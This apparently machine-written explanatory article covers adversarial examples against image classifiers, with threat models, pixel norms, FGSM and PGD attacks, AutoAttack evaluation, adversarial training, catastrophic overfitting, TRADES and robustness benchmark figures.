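# Adversarial Training and Defensive Distillation as Defenses Against Adversarial Examples, and Why Semantic Perturbations Can Evade Them

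## Adversarial examples, threat models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. For example, a person still sees a panda in an altered photograph, but a neural network that recognized the original classifies it as something else. Two of the best-known defenses are adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs chosen to cause as much error as possible, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Most research on both concerns alterations that change each pixel very little. Semantic perturbations instead shift an object's color, its position or some attribute of a face, and they may change nearly every pixel a lot while preserving the image's meaning. Whether they evade the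 two defenses depends on what the designers of each defense claimed it could do, and some terms must be defined to state those claims precisely.

### What an image classifier computes

A classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A greyscale image of $h \times w$ pixels is a list of $hw$ numbers, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white; a color image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions turn these numbers into one raw score per class. The raw scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. A last step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

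$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

People read $p_i$ as the probability of class $i$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_i$. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class is also the one with the largest logit.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it falls toward 0. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little) and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the *input*, $\nabla_x L$, which shows whether slightly increasing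 each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Most of the attacks below use this gradient.

Three image datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet contains more than 14 million hand-labeled photographs, but the usual benchmark uses only a thousand of its categories, and networks commonly take the images at 224 by 224 pixels. With three color values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image of that size is a list of 150,528.

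### Why tiny changes are enough

Gradient-based attacks predate the current wave of deep learning. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, used gradient descent to alter malicious PDF files so that they evaded several kinds of classifier, while limiting how much each file could change. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network assign $x + r$ to $l$. They found such a change for every sample on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet labeled every altered image an ostrich.

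This was odd because random noise does much less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to MNIST digits to make them hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. Their adversarial versions, with about one-sixteenth of the distortion, reduced it to 0%. Networks therefore tolerate random changes fairly well but fail when inputs change in particular directions.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs nothing exotic. Take a purely linear score $w \cdot x$, and let the attacker change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best the attacker can do is to push every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own weight's sign. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by

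$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

The limit on each input stays the same as $n$ grows, but the total effect grows with $n$.

Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, every weight has size 0.01, and the attacker can change each value by 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The attacker can then shift the score by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. Suppose also that a positive score $s$ means "cat" and the model computes the probability of a cat as $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The model gives an image with a score of 0.5 a 62% probability of being a cat. The attack lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the answer flips. If the attacker had picked the signs at random, as in the noise result above, the 3,072 changes would mostly have cancelled, and the typical shift would have been about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

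Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because designers favor nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Their best evidence was that an attack that treats the network as linear succeeds with little computation.

### Threat models

Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In image classification, the attacker usually wants either any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Capabilities and knowledge matter more here, so "threat model" will refer to which alterations the attacker may make and what the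 attacker knows about the model.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the weights and how the defense works, and can compute gradients directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs, but can still use transfer, which means training a substitute network, attacking it, and using the resulting images on the real target. Biggio and colleagues already did this, fitting the substitute to labels from the target where they could get them. Transfer works because networks share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a separate network with layers of 100 units got 20.3% of them wrong, whereas random noise of greater average size caused it no errors. The same digits fooled the network they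 were made for 100% of the time, and transfer is generally weaker than attacking the target directly.

Carlini and colleagues want defenses tested in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full knowledge. Their reason comes from cryptography, where a method that is safe only while it stays secret is not expected to stay safe for long. A defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also want the attack to be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defense being tested.

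Carlini and colleagues add that if the designers of a defense claim robustness to changes of a certain kind and size, an attack that uses another kind of change has not broken the defense. Such an attack may still show that the defense is of little practical use, and they consider that work important.

### Norms and budgets

The allowed alterations usually form a norm ball: all inputs within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, the budget, of the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances in common use. All belong to one family, where $v$ is the difference between the two images:

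$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

- $L_0$ counts how many pixels differ, however much each one differs. (It is the limiting case as $p$ goes to 0, without the outer root.)
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget may touch every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

The usual perturbation budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets them at 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet. Papers commonly use 0.3 in $L_\infty$ for MNIST, where the images are nearly pure black and white.

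These balls do not contain one another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that $L_2$ budget can instead change one value by half its range, which is far outside the $L_\infty$ ball. Robustness measured in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in another.

### Two standard attacks

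The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the linear argument turned into a recipe:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this attack made one small network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

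One step is crude, though, since the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

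$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point that leaves the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ ball, the projection clips any value that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ so that it differs from its original value by exactly $\varepsilon$. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball, and a careful tester repeats it from several starting points.

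PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly higher peaks. Their results are decent evidence for this in the networks they examined, but the conjecture was too optimistic about networks in general.

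### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Ideal robust accuracy is the share it would classify correctly under *every* change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute that for a large network, since the problem is NP-hard even for very small ones. Random sampling is no substitute because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

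Testers therefore estimate robustness by attacking the model. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but after a failed one the tester cannot tell whether the model is robust there or the attack was too weak. The published figure is usually the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound on the true share of robust images, and a better attack can only lower it. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound, often a very loose one. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors.

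Stronger attacks lower measured accuracy even on good models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all tested on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. One of them, a ResNet-101, has a clean accuracy of 71.0%. Its accuracy falls to 46.5% under a 100-step PGD attack and to 42.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. AutoAttack's success rate is therefore about 41%. The best of the four, a Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 79.7%, which falls to 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

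AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, who had traced many inflated results to two ordinary faults in PGD. One is the fixed step size, which testers often chose badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this state without changing a single answer the network gives. It is one form of gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Croce and Hein's remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the logits:

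$$\frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiply every logit by a thousand and the thousand cancels. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, their improved PGD with cross-entropy left 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. A version with the new loss left 41.2%.

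The full ensemble runs four attacks in sequence: PGD with an automatic step size on the cross-entropy loss, the same attack on the new loss, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Each attack is run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that use no randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8, including one that fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

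That result is a good reason to distrust robustness figures from before 2020 unless someone has retested the model. But AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. RobustBench, which relies on it, excludes models that use randomness, have zero gradients or solve an optimization problem for each input, because these features can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled other attack ensembles that matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 defenses. They also object to measuring robustness at a single budget, because robust accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ grows and the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

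### What pixel distance stands in for

By definition, an adversarial example must keep the same correct label as the original input, but no formula exists for checking this. Researchers use a norm ball as a stand-in, limiting the change to a size small enough that the meaning presumably survives. They often adopted this choice from earlier work. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks, each with over 100 citations, and found that 27 used such norms, half of them because other papers had.

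Pixel distance is an unreliable measure of whether a change preserves an image's label. A large change can leave the label the same. Brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog by a tenth of the brightness range produces an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1, more than three times the usual budget, and an $L_2$ distance of about 5.5, eleven times the budget, but the photograph still shows a frog. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation has the same effect. A small change can also alter the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also made two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, one with a pineapple pasted over the bird and one with random noise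 added. Both versions are the same $L_2$ distance from the original, but only the noisy one still shows a goldfinch.

A better distance would be useful, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

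Researchers still use norm balls because they are precise and because a model's failure inside one is informative. Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threat models. They also say that robustness inside the ball does not carry over to changes outside it.

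## How adversarial training works and what it promises

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on each training image. Adversarial training first runs an attack on the image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered copy, which keeps the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way in 2014, using their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues introduced the form that researchers now treat as standard and stated most clearly what it should achieve.

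### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ over images $x$ and their labels $y$. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the images come from, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\mathcal{S}$ is again the set of allowed changes, usually an $L_\infty$ ball. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Statisticians have long studied such problems, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onward.

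For a linear model the inner maximum has an exact formula. Take the cat classifier from the previous section, with score $w\cdot x$. On an image of a cat, the worst allowed change lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-(w\cdot x\,-\,\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|)}\Big).$$

In that example the clean score was 0.5 and the attack lowered it by 0.96, which raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the clean image, while adversarial training minimizes the loss on the attacked one. In adversarial training, each weight therefore incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times its size. Roughly, a weight on a pixel helps only if the pixel's average brightness differs between cats and other animals by more than $2\varepsilon$, because the attacker can close a smaller gap by moving both groups toward each other. Ordinary training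 also adds up thousands of fainter differences, which the attack exploits.

### One training step

Deep networks have no such formula, so the trainer has to search for the worst change. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ball.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run $k$ steps of PGD on each image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 inside a ball of 8/255. For MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 inside a ball of 0.3.
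4. Compute the loss on the altered images with the original labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

The trainer updates the weights using only the altered images. It has to repeat the attack every time an image comes up, since the weights have changed and the old altered copy may no longer be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several random starts per step, because each image gets a new start in the next pass through the data.

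This training takes a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs another pair. A training step with $k$ attack steps therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). That is eight times as much for the CIFAR-10 recipe and 41 times for the MNIST one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that the CIFAR-10 training took about four days on a single graphics processor. Its "free" method saves time by getting gradients for both the image and the weights from one backward pass. It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the change to each image can build up.

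### Why the update uses the gradient at the worst case

The last step of the loop treats the altered image as if it were fixed data. This needs a justification, because the worst change itself depends on the weights. The usual one is Danskin's theorem, a classical result about maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states it for this setting, and for a single image it reads

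$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change that attains the maximum. If one change is strictly worse than all the others, then a tiny movement of the weights barely shifts it, and the maximum has the same slope as the loss at that change.

The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks. It assumes that the loss has no kinks, although common network components have them, and it assumes that the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller set of changes.

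Mądry and colleagues overlooked a third problem. They stated as a corollary that the gradient at *any* change to an image that maximizes the loss gives a direction of improvement, but this is false when there are ties. Latorre and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarizes the problem. Suppose a network has two weights, and two different changes to an image tie for the worst loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is $(1, 2)$ at one and $(1, -2)$ at the other. A small step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient lowers the first loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second by $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss goes up. Reducing only the first weight would have lowered both losses.

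Exact ties between peaks are presumably rare, but near-ties are common. The 100,000 random restarts described in the previous section reached many separate peaks with almost the same loss, and a weight update of finite size can change which one is highest. The case for the method is therefore mostly empirical. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, so any errors the updates made on single images did not prevent the overall decline.

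### From one-step to multi-step training

Training on FGSM images amounts to solving the inner problem as though the loss were linear across the whole ball. It costs only about twice as much as ordinary training, and for a while it seemed to work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, recount how attacks with several smaller steps then defeated it. Mądry and colleagues measured the failure on a wide CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255:

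| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row looks suspicious even without its last column, because the network does better on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to each image, and it produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to infer the label from them, which researchers call label leaking.

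The failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting often happens suddenly, in the middle of a training run that seemed to be going well. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the network overfits to the weak attack, which is different from overfitting to the training images.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In a standard FGSM run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights at short intervals. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Meanwhile, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82, where 1 would mean they agree, to 0, which means they are unrelated. From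 then on, the one-step attack did no harm, and the network was in effect training on clean images.

This is gradient masking. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear around the image, and *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) links FGSM's failure to the loss suddenly becoming nonlinear. Weak multi-step attacks also fail. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, although a ten-step attack broke the network.

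Training does not repair the damage because nothing in the training loss pushes the weights back. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed version. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, instead liken the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that determines a network's answer, because the one-step changes contain patterns that distinguish the classes. The two accounts may well be compatible, since Pan describes where the weights go and Zhao and colleagues describe what the network then responds to.

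The simplest remedy is a random start. When Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM from the original image, it got 0% right under a strong PGD attack. Starting from a random point in the ball raised accuracy to 44%, and a slightly larger step of 10/255 raised it to 46%. A step of 16/255, which pushes every pixel to the edge of the ball, brought it back to 0%. FGSM training took 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts took 69 minutes and reached 51%. Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training, but in their own results it was five points less accurate under attack.

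A random start also does not reliably prevent the collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network, schedule and data. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.15 points for PGD training with averaged weights.

Another remedy, GradAlign, keeps the loss close to linear so that a single step remains a good attack. It comes from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) and adds a penalty to the training loss. In the notation of *SORA* (2026), the penalty is

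$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at both places. GradAlign prevents the collapse but makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, which uses up most of the saving.

Pan's remedy is to monitor accuracy under PGD on held-out images and reset the weights to their running average whenever that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with two extra loss terms, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and none of four runs collapsed. Pan concedes that four good runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the running average eventually loses its robustness along with the weights.

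One-step training can come close to multi-step training. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in 43 to 49 minutes, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% in 117 minutes. But one-step methods are faster because they solve the inner problem less well, and even a few PGD steps may not be enough. *FreeLB* (2019) cites evidence that PGD training with too few steps leaves a sharply curved loss, which stronger attacks can exploit.

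### The 2017 experiments

The restart experiment was Mądry and colleagues' main evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough to train on. On both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the losses at the peaks were close together, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. If this holds in general, a trainer who lowers the loss at whichever peak PGD finds is lowering something close to the worst-case loss.

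They also found that robustness needs larger networks. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images, while a robust one also has to separate the balls of perturbed images around them, which takes a more complicated boundary. On MNIST, they started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

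Their best MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under 40-step PGD from one random start, and to 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps from 20 starts. The CIFAR-10 figure of 45.8% was also the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks produced. They called it significant "but still far from satisfactory". The 89.3% and 45.8% figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, measured with the attacks of 2017. Several of the methods above have since passed the CIFAR-10 figure under a harder test.

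The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to see how it resisted the attack. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel darker than some threshold $t$. If a pixel's value is below $t-\varepsilon$, no allowed change can raise it past the threshold. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so these filters block most of what the attacker can do. When they built such features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

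### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective combines two demands, that the network be right on the clean image and that its answer stay the same across the ball. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, pulled them apart. They write the robust error, the share of images on which some allowed change leads to a wrong answer, as a sum:

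$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of clean images the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of images it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to make it get them wrong. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7%. PGD made it misclassify another 41.5% of the images, for a total error under attack of 54.2%.

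The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this, TRADES, gives each demand its own term. It is usually written with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

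Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the ball around the image, and $\beta$ sets how much stability counts. (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$.)

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 at the worst point of the ball. The accuracy term is $-\log 0.9\approx 0.11$ and the divergence is about 0.23. With $\beta=6$, a value Zhang and colleagues used, the total is 1.46, nearly all of it from the stability term. The min-max loss for the same image is $-\log 0.6\approx 0.51$.

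Because the second term does not contain the label, the trainer can compute it on unlabeled images, and it rewards a stable answer even where the answer is wrong. The attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original, so PGD could not move from there.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) notes that the TRADES loss is an upper bound on the min-max loss when $\beta$ is at least 1. This follows from the triangle inequality if the differences between outputs are measured with a true distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a true distance, and the bound can fail for it. In the example above, $\beta=1$ gives a TRADES loss of 0.33, which is less than the min-max loss of 0.51. TRADES is therefore a different objective, and a low TRADES loss does not by itself imply a low worst-case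 loss.

The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0% under the same attack, with clean accuracy 2.4 points higher than that of TRADES. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still list TRADES and PGD training among the standard baselines.

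Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with points on a line whose correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can fool it at every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. However, the allowed changes alter the correct label, so the altered points are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The example shows what happens when the allowed changes are too large for the task, but it does not prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict on photographs.

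### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

Mądry and colleagues valued the min-max objective mainly because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no allowed change to the image fools the network. With cross-entropy, the guarantee holds when the true maximum of the loss over $\mathcal{S}$ is below $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The correct label then has more than half of the probability at every point of $\mathcal{S}$, so the network classifies them all correctly.

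But adversarial training uses the highest loss that PGD finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Catastrophic overfitting shows how large this gap can be when the attack is weak.

Above 0.69, maximizing the loss can also miss an error. Suppose there are three classes, and one allowed change gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with the correct class first. The loss is 1.08, but the answer is still right. Another allowed change gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximizes the loss picks the first change and misses the error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that using a substitute such as cross-entropy in place of the error removes all guarantees about the trained classifier's robustness. The paper proposes a version in which the attacker and the trainer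 optimize different quantities. This version is about as robust as standard adversarial training, which suggests that the difference between loss and error matters more for the theory than for the results.

The guarantee also concerns the images in the training set, while users care about new ones. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, prove a bound of the form

$$\text{expected robust error}\;\le\;\text{robust error on the training set}+\Omega,$$

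where $\Omega$ depends on the network's weights and the size of the training set, among other things. Wang and colleagues argue that the second term matters in practice. In their account, adversarial training builds robust regions around the training images, and the complicated boundary between those regions leaves room for errors on images it has not covered.

Adversarial training gives empirical robustness, meaning that the network has withstood every attack tried so far. A certified defense comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given image can alter the network's answer, but Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that these guarantees fell short of the robustness that adversarial training showed in tests.

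Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would not guarantee robustness to changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, because the objective contains no term for them. The MNIST network's thresholds block changes of up to 0.3, the budget it trained on. When Mądry and colleagues let the attacker go slightly beyond that budget, the network's accuracy dropped sharply. The brightened frog photograph from the previous section likewise lies outside the usual CIFAR-10 ball, so the objective places no limit on the network's loss there.

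The formula also allows $\mathcal{S}$ to be something other than a norm ball, such as a set of rotations or color shifts, provided that the trainer can search it for the worst case. Mądry and colleagues wanted $\mathcal{S}$ to capture which images look alike to people and used the $L_\infty$ ball as one natural choice. They called "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" an important direction for future research.

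## How robust adversarially trained networks are, and at what cost

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classifies 44.0% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, according to RobustBench. The best networks trained for the same threat model now reach about 75%. On ImageNet, the best published robust accuracy rose from 38.6% in 2022 to 71.0% in 2024. Most of the progress since 2019 came from using more training images and computation. All of these networks lose some accuracy on clean images in exchange for robustness.

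### Where the figures stand

RobustBench is still the main leaderboard, but Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that its newest entries date from 2024. Its top CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. On ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* set the 2022 record of 38.61%, and Bunzel gives 62.12% as the leaderboard's current best.

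| Network | Year | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | 2017 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 2019 | 7.9/255 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 images only | 2020 | 8/255 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra images | 2020 | 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 2023 | 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
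| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million generated images | 2024 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, generated images | 2025 | 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Swin-B | 2022 | 4/255 | 74.36% | 38.61% |
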